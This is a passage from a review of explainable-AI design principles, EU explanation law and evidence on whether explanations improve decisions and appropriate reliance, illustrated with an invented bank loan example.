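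Until someone runs such a test, the objection seems strongest against models that explain their own answers and weakest against text that a system has checked against a table. Even checked text can be wrong if designers follow the principle of coherent narratives too literally. Meske and colleagues recommend clear causal chains from inputs to outputs, but a SHAP table contains only contributions. A language model would have to fill in the causal links from general knowledge about lending, and those links may misdescribe the scoring model.

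The bank could avoid this by choosing the inputs and figures before the language model writes the letter, and by keeping the two kinds of reason apart. The letter could state that debt and missed payments raised the applicant's score and add, as general information, that lenders consider large debts a risk because they leave borrowers less money for repayments.

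## How far the published principles agree and how designers use them

Much of the published advice on explainable AI sounds alike. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the principles for human-centred explainable AI overlap, using the principles themselves as data. Human-centred explainable AI means designing explanations around how people make decisions and communicate.

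### 330 principles from 35 papers

The researchers searched Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library, a computer science database, for papers published before November 2023. After removing duplicates and unsuitable documents, they had 414 papers. Of these, 62 contained suitable design principles, and 35 of the 62 presented them explicitly as advice on human-centred explanations. The 35 papers yielded 246 principles. Some combined several demands, for example that an explanation should be both timely and adapted to the reader's expertise. The researchers split these into separate principles, which brought the total to 330.

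They then sorted the 330 principles by subject into 43 groups, or codes, and the codes into four areas. The largest area, with 137, concerns the explanations themselves and the algorithms behind them. Another 88 describe characteristics that a human-centred system should have, 54 concern the people who use it, and 51 concern the design process.

The largest code has 19 principles and covers the information an explanation should include, such as the inputs, the output and reference values for comparison. Adaptability comes next with 15, then appropriate simplicity with 13, and feature importance and similar or dissimilar cases with 12 each. Hughes and colleagues regard ten characteristics as the core of the field's advice. The loan examples here are invented:

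| Characteristic | Principles | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | 15 | The officer and the applicant can get different amounts of detail |
| Appropriately simple | 13 | The letter avoids terms such as "baseline" |
| Traceable | 10 | The officer can follow the score back to the evidence behind it |
| Accurate | 8 | The stated reasons match the model |
| Interactive | 8 | The officer can request more information |
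| Time-sensitive | 8 | The explanation arrives when the officer needs it and uses current data |
| Consistent | 7 | Explanations have a familiar form from one case to the next |
| Controllable | 7 | The officer can overrule the score |
| Conversational | 7 | The applicant can ask follow-up questions |
| Understandable | 5 | Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can follow it |

The papers agree less than the list suggests. Even if all 15 principles on adaptability came from different papers, 20 of the 35 papers would have offered none. Only the code on information could appear in more than half of them. Researchers may still agree with a principle their paper leaves out, since they tend to report what their own study brought up. But the principles are also worded so generally that they are easy to agree with. Nobody would dispute that an explanation should be appropriately simple,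 yet two designers who accept this principle could still disagree about every sentence in the bank's letter.

The boundaries between codes are also uncertain. An outside coder who had not seen the analysis sorted the 330 principles again, and the researchers compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of principles that both coders put in the same code, and pₑ is the share they would match by chance. Kappa was 0.66, above the researchers' threshold of 0.61 for "substantial" agreement. With 43 codes, chance would produce a match about 3% of the time, assuming both coders used each code about as often as the final counts suggest. The coders therefore agreed on about two thirds of the 330 principles and put roughly 110 in different codes. Some mismatches arose because the outside coder knew human-computer interaction but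 not explanation methods, and others because codes resembled each other. The researchers then clarified the definitions but report no second test, so a difference between seven principles and eight means very little.

The number of principles in a code also depends on how finely its sources divide their advice. Sokol and Flach's paper supplied 42 of the 330 principles, while the seven shortest lists together supplied 16. Health care accounts for 15 of the 35 papers and 155 (47%) of the principles. Hughes and colleagues conclude that their codes apply across domains and types of user, because most codes draw on several of each. This is good evidence that researchers in several fields recommend the same things, but much weaker evidence that a principle from a hospital will work in a bank.

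It is also unclear how many of the recommendations are independent. Hughes and colleagues point out that some papers restate earlier principles without citing them. For example, Gu and colleagues concluded that explanations should be traceable but did not cite Sokol and Flach, who had already reached that conclusion, whereas He and colleagues cited Miller when they recommended tailoring explanations to the user. The review does not count how common either practice is. This matters because 19 of the 35 papers drew on user studies. Two teams that reach the same principle separately from their own users each add evidence for it, but if the second team absorbed the idea from the first, a reader who counts both papers counts some of the evidence twice.

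The review also covers only part of the literature. It includes the four principles of Chromik and Butz, the fraud principles of Cirqueira and colleagues, and the skin-lesion principles of Bunde and colleagues, but leaves out the general design theory of Herm and colleagues and the hate-speech principles of Meske and Bunde. Its search ended in November 2023, so it also misses the recent work on explanations written by language models.

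Condensing the principles sometimes changed their meaning. Under the code on certainty in the detailed results, a system should report its confidence in its recommendation. In the summary list, it should report its confidence that its *explanation* is correct. The bank would need different software for each, since a model can be confident about a score while SHAP describes the reasons for it badly. Another code concerns whether a task requires an explanation, but the summary list changes this to whether the task requires an AI system.

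Hughes and colleagues propose defining human-centred explainable AI as a design process whose explanations should have "one or more" of the ten characteristics. This is too lenient, because a letter that gave the applicant a false reason would have at least one of them if it was written in plain English.

### Where the principles conflict

Only three of the 330 principles deal with trade-offs. All three come from papers that offer general advice rather than advice for one application, even though designers of particular systems must face trade-offs constantly.

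The most common conflict is probably between completeness and simplicity. One of the 35 papers, by Anderson and colleagues, recommends both that explanations be complete and that they not overwhelm the user. Suppose the bank's model has 40 inputs. Two raise an applicant's score by 0.10 each, and the other 38 raise it by an average of 0.006. Few applicants would read a complete table of all 40, but a simpler letter that names only the two largest would omit inputs that together raise the score by about 0.23, more than the 0.20 from the two it names.

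To address part of this problem, Sokol and Flach recommend that if users cannot adjust an explanation's complexity, it should be as simple as possible unless they ask for more. This rule works for an officer who knows what to ask, but less well for applicants, because people seldom notice that an explanation has left something out, as Xuan and colleagues found.

Adaptation can conflict with consistency. If the bank adapts every letter to its reader, two applicants with the same financial record may compare letters and find different reasons. The bank can avoid much of this by adapting only the wording and level of detail. Consistency is also useful because, as Hughes and colleagues note, unusual results stand out more when explanations normally take a familiar form. But one of their sources also recommends that designers challenge users' habits, which a familiar screen may reinforce.

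Other conflicts depend on the situation. In an emergency, a timely explanation may matter more than a traceable one. An explanation that suits one group may harm another, so He and colleagues advise designers to measure whether it does. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility can also conflict with fidelity.

None of these works gives designers a general method for choosing between principles. Hughes and colleagues say that the field still needs guidance on which characteristics a system needs in a given context and how to implement and measure them. A designer could make some progress by treating some principles as requirements and others as matters of degree. The bank's designers, for example, could require every letter to be accurate, then try different lengths and keep the one that applicants understand best.

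### The four NIST principles

A much shorter list comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and standards. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it after a public workshop and a period for comments. They accept that not every AI system needs to explain itself. For those that do, they propose four principles:

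- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

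The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a wrong or unreadable explanation would satisfy it. The second requires explanations to be understandable, and the third requires them to be accurate. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. For example, a credit model may correctly predict that someone will default while its explanation gives the wrong cause.

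These three principles roughly match characteristics in the longer list. "Meaningful" covers much of what Hughes and colleagues call adaptable, appropriately simple and understandable. "Explanation accuracy" covers what they call accurate and part of what they call traceable.

The fourth principle requires a system to withhold an answer when it cannot give a reliable one. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it can find no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program should say so and not guess the species. Hughes and colleagues have codes for reporting confidence and for explaining a system's strengths and weaknesses, but none of their 43 codes requires this.

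To apply this principle, the bank would have to separate risk from uncertainty. A score of 0.55 is a prediction that 55 of 100 similar applicants will default, and there may be good evidence for that figure. A score of 0.10 could be far less reliable if the applicant had just arrived from abroad and the training data included hardly anyone like that. In that case, the system should pass the application to an officer without a score. Phillips and colleagues do not specify how confident a system has to be, so the bank would need to choose a threshold and check it against past cases.

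Their list does not settle the conflict between accuracy and simplicity either. They point out that a neuroscience professor explains a finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and a parent, and that a tornado warning is useful because it is brief, even though it does not say why forecasters issued it. They conclude that the right balance depends on the application, the users and the task. Drawing on earlier work by Gilpin and colleagues, they add one limit, that a compromise between clarity and completeness must not hide a system's important limitations. That would rule out a letter kept short by omitting that the model had little data on people like the applicant.

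According to the 2021 NIST report, no known system could hold a two-way conversation about its explanations, asking the user questions in return. Language models have since made such conversations common.

### What EU law requires

The principles from researchers and NIST are voluntary, but a company that breaks EU law on explanations can end up in court. Dun & Bradstreet Austria ended up there after it assessed a customer's credit and a mobile phone operator then refused that customer. The Court of Justice's ruling in the case, C-203/22, interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

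The phone operator had refused the contract, but the duty to explain fell on the company that produced the assessment. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. When a bank buys its scores from an agency, the agency may therefore also owe the applicant an explanation.

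The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, and the explanation must be concise and intelligible. In NIST's terms, the Court requires both explanation accuracy and meaningfulness, and a company cannot sacrifice one for the other. The counterfactual information that the Court suggested might not be enough on its own, because an applicant who is told "you would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt" still does not know which other data the bank used.

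Phillips and colleagues worried that several explanations together could expose a company's intellectual property. The Court held that a company may not simply refuse to explain a decision on these grounds. It has to give the information it claims is secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement.

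| Rule | Who must provide information | Who receives it | What it must enable or include | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision | The person affected | Which personal data the system used and how, so that the person can challenge the decision | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The organisation that uses it | Interpreting the output and using it appropriately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
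| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act is closest to what most design researchers are trying to achieve for professional users. It requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*) but does not specify whether a developer should use SHAP, counterfactuals or an interpretable model, which leaves it as open as "appropriately simple".

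The article was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

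The postponement does not extend to Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged. But it is unclear how much protection the right gives at present, because it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date, unless the systems' designs later change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption could let a private bank keep its current scoring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

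Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for many automated refusals the GDPR would apply instead. Article 86 is more likely to matter when a loan officer makes the decision after looking at a score. It covers only Annex III systems, so a patient whose diagnosis depends on AI in a medical device would have no right under Article 86 unless the system is also on that list.

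For both the Court and Article 86, the explanation is mainly for the person affected by the decision. The published principles are less useful here. The closest code in the review by Hughes and colleagues, user scepticism, has eight principles about letting *users* question a result. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs more than that, including the name of someone at the bank with the authority to change it.

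### Turning principles into tools

Even a principle that everyone accepts leaves designers with a blank screen. Several recent projects try to fill the gap with something more practical.

Maathuis, Kolkman and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Explanation Design Through Interaction Patterns in Human-AI Decision Support*, developed "Explanation Stream Patterns" from a study with experts in various fields. An interaction pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, and these patterns organise the order in which a user receives explanations. Some reveal details gradually, while others use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they continue. In the loan case, one such sequence might be:

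1. The officer reads the application and records a provisional decision.
2. The system shows its score and the two largest contributions.
3. If the officer and the system disagree, the officer must open the full table before deciding.
4. The officer records the final decision and the reason for it.

This sequence eases the conflict between completeness and simplicity by showing the short and full explanations at different times. It is also specific enough for a programmer to build and a researcher to test. However, it skips the full table whenever the officer and the system agree, even when both are wrong.

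The Dutch *Guideline for user interface design of explainable AI* (Leijnen, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the law and calls a system sufficiently explainable if it meets the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act and its users can use it properly. It works through one problem from the financial sector in detail and shows how to change the interface to make the AI explainable. Designers can adapt these examples to other problems. A worked example is likely to help a small bank more than another list of characteristics would. Anyone using the guide now will need to check its legal dates against the 2026 amendment.

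*Explainable by Design* (Casey and Sousa, 2025) gives interface designers five cards that introduce the theory, 14 guidelines with questions to ask themselves, and a decision tree for selecting interface patterns. Casey and Sousa drew the guidelines from the literature and revised them after two expert reviews. In a workshop, experienced designers then sorted patterns by scope (one output, the whole system or both), user need, and timing (before, during or after the interaction).

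The sorting shows that designers may use the word "explanation" loosely. They classified "manual overrides" as a local explanation, along with patterns such as comparing the input with the output. An override button is valuable because it lets a loan officer reject a score, but it does not explain how the model arrived at that score. A designer who relied on the decision tree could add the button and wrongly believe that the screen now explained the decision.

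*Navigating the XAI Forest* (Haas, Weiher and colleagues, 2026) addresses the earlier choice of explanation method with a tree-based tool that recommends XAI methods to suit the context. A simple tree for the bank could branch first on who will read the explanation. It would recommend a counterfactual for an applicant who wants to know what to change, and an attribution for one who wants to know which facts counted. For a developer looking for faults in the model, it would recommend a global method.

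The experts interviewed by Herm and colleagues could not supply this kind of guidance when asked what made an explanation adequate. But a tree's recommendations can be no better than the evidence used to build it. A tree based on users' ratings would hardly distinguish the four methods that Meza Martínez compared, while one based on how well users predicted the model's other decisions would favour Anchors.

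### Evidence that designers use them

There is little published evidence that designers use these tools or the principles behind them in ordinary work. Maathuis and colleagues argue that their patterns are practical. The designers in Casey and Sousa's workshop helped make a tool, but they did not use the finished version on a project. High percentages of developers and designers said they would adopt the hate-speech and skin-lesion principles, but these answers only show what they intended to do.

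The clearest signs of reuse come from other researchers. Four of the 35 papers in the review by Hughes and colleagues based their principles on existing guidelines, including ones from Google, the standards body ISO and an EU expert group. Lei and colleagues built one prototype for each of Chromik and Butz's four principles. These cases show that people outside the original team can use a published principle, though researchers have more time and reason to do so than a bank's designers.

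A direct test would not be difficult to organise. Researchers could give 20 design teams the same loan case and let half of them use a pattern collection or decision tree. They could then show applicants each team's refusal letter and ask them to name the main reasons for the refusal and a change that would reverse it. If applicants understood the letters from teams with the tool no better than the other letters, the tool would have failed at its main purpose, however highly the designers rated it. The researchers could also check six months later which teams had opened it again.

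## Whether explanations improve understanding and decisions

Researchers can compare refusal letters by checking each explanation against the model, asking people what they think of it, or testing what people can do after reading it. An explanation that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

### How researchers score an explanation

Researchers can measure fidelity without involving any users. Some explanations are simplified copies of a model. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes how developers train a readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, to approximate a complex one. If f is the original model and g the simplified one, fidelity is the share of test cases in which both give the same output:

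fidelity = number of cases where g(x) = f(x) / number of cases

If the bank's model and a three-rule summary of it agree on 920 of 1,000 applications, the summary's fidelity is 92%. This figure can mislead when one outcome is rare. If the model refuses only 80 of the 1,000 applicants, a summary that approves everyone also has 92% fidelity, but it is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are the decisions people most want explained.

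Researchers need other tests for heatmaps and charts of influential inputs, because these make no decisions to compare with the model's. They can change the top-ranked inputs and see whether the prediction flips, as Cirqueira and colleagues did. Or they can create artificial data in which they know what determines the answer, and check whether the explanation points to it. The two approaches can give conflicting results for the same explanation, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

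The other common measures require people:

| Measure | In the loan case | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The rules and the model agree on 920 of 1,000 applications | Whether anyone can follow the rules |
| Prediction test | Officers guess what the model will decide about new applicants | Whether the model's decisions are right |
| Self-rated understanding | Officers say how well they understand the model | Whether they do |
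| Satisfaction | Officers say how much they like the explanation | Whether it is true, or of any use |
| Trust | Officers say whether they would rely on the score | Whether the score deserves it |
| Task accuracy | The bank compares officers' decisions with the correct ones | Whether the explanation or the score alone helped |

An officer could predict all of the model's decisions and still repeat all its mistakes. An officer who is right 75% of the time could also reach 90% accuracy without reading any explanations, by always following a model that is right 90% of the time. Self-ratings, such as those of understanding and trust, also tend to rise together. When Truss and colleagues added AI-written text to charts, each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with about 0.68 of a point more trust.

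### Faithful explanations that people still misread

Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations help people predict what an AI will do. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each graph contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place, among random ups and downs of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the graph that supposedly mattered, but people had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys decided the class.

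The researchers randomly assigned participants to heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, with the rest of the highlighting shifted to one side. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 graphs with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Guessing would get half right. Participants then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the true region | Average correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
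|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The result for 85% is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference, probably because most people at 70% were already close to guessing.

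With perfect heatmaps, some participants predicted the AI very well while others stayed near 50%, a split the averages don't show. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who did well, and at 70% and 55% fidelity nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right. Perfect fidelity therefore helped but was far from sufficient. Some people also predicted accurately but then described the wrong pattern, so two tests of understanding can give different results for the same person.

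Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their success at predicting, but only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This is a problem for researchers who rely on questionnaires, because real explanations are rarely perfect. However, the finding is exploratory, and almost everyone scored close to chance with less correct heatmaps, so there was little success for the ratings to match.

Baer and colleagues chose a task in which nobody could use prior knowledge. A loan officer, by contrast, can compare a dubious explanation with years of experience, which may make the error easier or harder to notice. The percentages also don't transfer directly to other explanations. A heatmap shifted by 15% and a set of rules that disagrees with the model in 15% of cases have different kinds of fault.

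### What most user studies measure

*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies published up to 2023. In 56 of them, all participants were what the reviewers call AI novices, a group that includes doctors and other professionals with little knowledge of machine learning.

Researchers measured trust much more often than most other qualities, though the review probably exaggerates this because its search only included papers containing "cognitive load", "trust" or "engagement". A more serious concern is that few of the questionnaires had been validated, meaning checked to see whether their questions measure what they are supposed to. Only four of the 28 questionnaires about trust were even partly validated, along with five of 18 about understandability, one of 15 about satisfaction with the explanation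 and one of 17 about its usefulness.

Only 26 of the 65 studies asked whether the explanation itself was useful or satisfying. Mangold and colleagues therefore distinguish the core system, which does the analysis or makes the recommendation, from its explanation. If a study doesn't ask about the two separately, users may praise the system for its good recommendations while ignoring its explanations, and the developers would not notice that the explanations were redundant.

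Mangold and colleagues advise researchers to use validated questionnaires and recommend the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which they consider the only validated one of its kind. Baer and colleagues used questions from the same scale but say that nobody has validated it psychometrically. Better questionnaires would make studies easier to compare, but they would still record people's opinions rather than test whether explanations improve understanding or decisions.

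Opinions about explanation formats can differ, as a test in finance shows. For *Designing effective explainable AI*, researchers created up to five versions of each of four explanation types: influential inputs, counterfactuals, similar cases and rules. Three underwriters at a business lender and three consultants at a car insurer compared the versions in pairs and rated each on 11 criteria. Four other specialists, including a compliance officer and a developer, then divided an imaginary $100 among the versions of each type.

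The six users tended to prefer the versions they found easy to use, with a correlation of about 0.5 at both companies. Their preferences correlated much less with whether they felt they understood a version (0.21 and 0.24). In 10 of 24 cases, a user's favourite was not the version they had given the highest total score.

The specialists often preferred different designs from the users. Among the designs for showing similar cases, they gave the most money, an average of $47.50, to a version that both groups of users had ranked last. The insurance consultants' favourite showed the boundary between outcomes as a wave. This proved confusing in the workshop because the wave suggested a gradual, uncertain boundary, while the model's boundary was sharp.

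These results come from six users and four specialists, so they are too uncertain to establish which format is best. Nobody made decisions with the designs, so "effective" in the title refers to preferences and ratings.

### How much explanations add to accuracy

Haag's meta-analysis of decisions covers 33 studies from 27 articles, in which people chose between options that were either right or wrong. Some participants saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, while others saw the prediction alone or had no help. Haag left out studies in which each person tried several kinds of support, because practice in one condition could affect the next.

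To put different tasks on one scale, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average accuracy with explained AI − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary. (Haag also applied a correction for small samples.) The results were:

| Explained AI compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
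| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Suppose loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An SMD of 0.52 would mean that AI with explanations raised their accuracy by almost 8 points over working alone. The explanation's own contribution, an SMD of 0.09, would be between 1 and 2 points, with an interval from almost nothing to about 2.5 points.

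Most of the benefit of AI assistance evidently comes from the prediction. Researchers who compare only explained AI with no AI can easily credit this benefit to the explanation. An experiment reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) avoided this problem by also testing predictions without explanations. Predictions tended to help people, but adding explanations did not improve their decisions further.

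An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covered nine articles and found no statistically significant effect of explanations compared with predictions alone. According to Haag, their estimate was similarly small, and they probably had too few studies for it to reach significance. Some articles appear in both analyses, so their agreement on the size of the effect is not fully independent evidence.

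Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, researchers exclude many participants after assigning them to groups or do not explain how they assigned them. Compared with AI alone, the gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The low-risk estimate did not differ significantly from zero. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, but without them the overall gain fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

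This pattern did not appear when the comparison was with no support. In that comparison, the low-risk studies had the larger effect (0.62 compared with 0.37), though the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI predictions help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that explaining them helps.

Haag also compared explanation types:

| Type | SMD compared with AI alone | 95% interval |
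|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution had a statistically significant effect of its own, but the differences between types were not significant, so this does not show that it works best. The wide intervals for examples and counterfactuals are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Haag also counted rules from methods such as Anchors as counterfactuals. Meza Martínez got different results for rules and counterfactuals, so combining them may obscure a difference in their effects.

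Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the conditions, in line with cognitive fit theory. The analysis only partly supports this. When Haag removed five unusual results from the comparison with AI alone, the average hardly changed, at 0.10, and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. The remaining studies look more like many studies of a small effect than a mixture of large successes and failures. But removing outliers always makes results look more alike, and the five may come from situations in which explanations matter.

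### Switching to the right answer and to the wrong one

An average near zero can also hide opposite changes within a study, if explanations lead people to accept more correct advice but also more incorrect advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted these changes separately in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation. Of these participants, 102 also saw a SHAP explanation.

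The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the car data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. Following this AI therefore made them less accurate, as one would expect when its recommendations were no better than chance. Explanations of a model that is usually right could have a different effect.

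To find out what part the explanations played, the researchers also asked participants how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. They fitted a statistical model in which an explanation makes the AI seem more transparent, and this affects harmful switches (those from right to wrong) in three ways:

- Directly, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches (−0.255).
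- They also trusted its competence more, and people with more trust made more harmful switches (0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211).
- They held the AI more responsible, and people who did so made more harmful switches (0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217).

These add up to 0.173 (−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217), so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations sometimes make decisions worse because they can undermine the scrutiny they are meant to encourage.

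This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they could not assign how transparent the AI seemed. Someone who already trusted the AI may have rated it as more transparent for that reason. The explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192), so their estimated effect on harmful switches through perceived transparency is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was 0.105, too small to rule out chance with 200 people.

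Matschak and colleagues also emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. Yet the overall association between perceived transparency and helpful switches was 0.174, nearly the same as for harmful ones. The experiment gives researchers good reason to count both kinds of switch, but it does not establish that explanations cause more harmful switches than helpful ones.

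### What the trials can say about design principles

Most of the trials in Haag's analysis compare a prediction with the same prediction plus one type of explanation. These trials come closest to testing the principle, found in nearly all the published lists, that a system should explain individual decisions. They support it only weakly as a way to make choices more accurate, but the evidence that explanations make users feel better informed is much stronger, as in the hate-speech experiment. Gregor and colleagues' schema helps here because it requires designers to state which aim they are pursuing.

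The trials provide much less evidence about complete systems. The welding prototype by Herm and colleagues had five dashboards, and a trial of a SHAP chart cannot measure their combined effect. The comparison groups also varied. In some studies, people in the "AI alone" group saw a confidence score, which many principles recommend, so those studies measured what the explanation added to a screen that already followed some of those principles.

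A well-designed system might do better than the average explanation in these trials. Xuan and colleagues helped people answer questions about a feature attribution by adding a chatbot and a second explanation, but nobody yet knows whether such additions also improve loan decisions.

Detecting an effect as small as Haag's average, an SMD of 0.09, would take more participants than design researchers usually recruit. A study with two equal groups would need nearly 4,000 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With about 350, the study would have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, which is more than three times as large. Finding no difference in accuracy among 40 participants is therefore very weak evidence that explanations have no effect, and a large difference in a study of that size should be replicated.

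A useful trial would give some officers only the score, others the score with a standard SHAP chart, and the rest the complete system. If officers using the complete system were no more accurate than those using the chart, the remaining principles would have added nothing to accuracy, whatever the officers thought of them.

### Contesting, learning and auditing

Defenders of explanations can reply that accuracy is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. In *Designing effective explainable AI*, seven experts gave possible requirements up to two stars each before the financial designs were drawn. Helping people understand how to change a decision scored highest, with an average of 1.8. Helping users recognise bias, letting them give feedback to the model, and encouraging them to take action, such as verifying information, each averaged 1.7. Increasing users' confidence in their decisions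 averaged 1.3.

A counterfactual can meet the top requirement even if it does not make the officer more accurate. The applicant who reads it did not take part in trials like those Haag analysed. Suppose the bank has recorded someone else's missed payments under the applicant's name. The officer has no reason to doubt the record, but an applicant who learns that missed payments raised the score can point out the mistake. A trial that scores officers against the bank's records might count the refusal as correct.

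This argument justifies a different test, but explanations still need testing. Researchers could plant errors in applicants' files and count how many people find them with each version of the letter. They could also check whether people can act on what they read. The insurance consultants gave the financial designs an average of only 3.2 out of 5 for this, although the experts had put it near the top of their list.

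Learning is another benefit that Haag's analysis largely leaves out. It excluded 19 articles because participants did not see an explanation during the task. In some cases, they saw it only afterwards, to prepare for the next one. An officer who studies explanations of past cases may judge later applicants better even when the system is unavailable. However, Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help, and incorrect explanations made them worse at the task when they later worked without the AI.

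Auditors look for bias and other faults across many decisions. Mohseni and colleagues describe how auditors can do this without explanations, by feeding a system new inputs and comparing the outputs. For example, an auditor could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in postcode. Such audits are slow and hard to extend to many algorithms, so a global explanation that shows postcode among the main inputs could help the auditor decide where to start.

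Auditors need different explanations than officers do. An auditor can spend a day on a table that an officer would never read, but needs an explanation with higher fidelity to the original model. If a simplified model agrees with the original in 92% of cases, the discrimination the auditor is looking for may be in the other 8%.

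## Principles for helping users judge when to rely on the system

Herm and colleagues made higher trust one of the goals of their design theory, and much earlier research on AI advice likewise tried to get people to follow more of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this goal suits a seller, such as a financial adviser who earns commission on every product a client buys. A bank's own loan officers sometimes know better than the model, so a bank that builds a system for them should instead aim for appropriate reliance, meaning that officers follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

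Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser but still follow the advice because it is the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject one suggestion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

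### Two rates and a hundred cases

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by having people decide alone, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise their decision. They count only the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. This gives two rates:

relative AI reliance = cases where the user starts wrong and adopts correct advice / all cases where the user starts wrong and the advice is correct

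relative self-reliance = cases where the user starts right and rejects wrong advice / all cases where the user starts right and the advice is wrong

Suppose the bank tests an officer on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows:

| Officer's first decision | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
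| Total | | 100 | 73 |

The officer's relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75, and the relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. The officer alone would get 55% of the cases right, the AI alone 75%, and the officer with the AI's advice gets 73%. The advice helps the officer a great deal, but the bank would do slightly better by always following the AI.

This is because the officer corrects 8 of the AI's mistakes but rejects its advice in 10 cases where it was right. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person with AI advice does better than the AI alone only if

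relative self-reliance × IA > (1 − relative AI reliance) × CA

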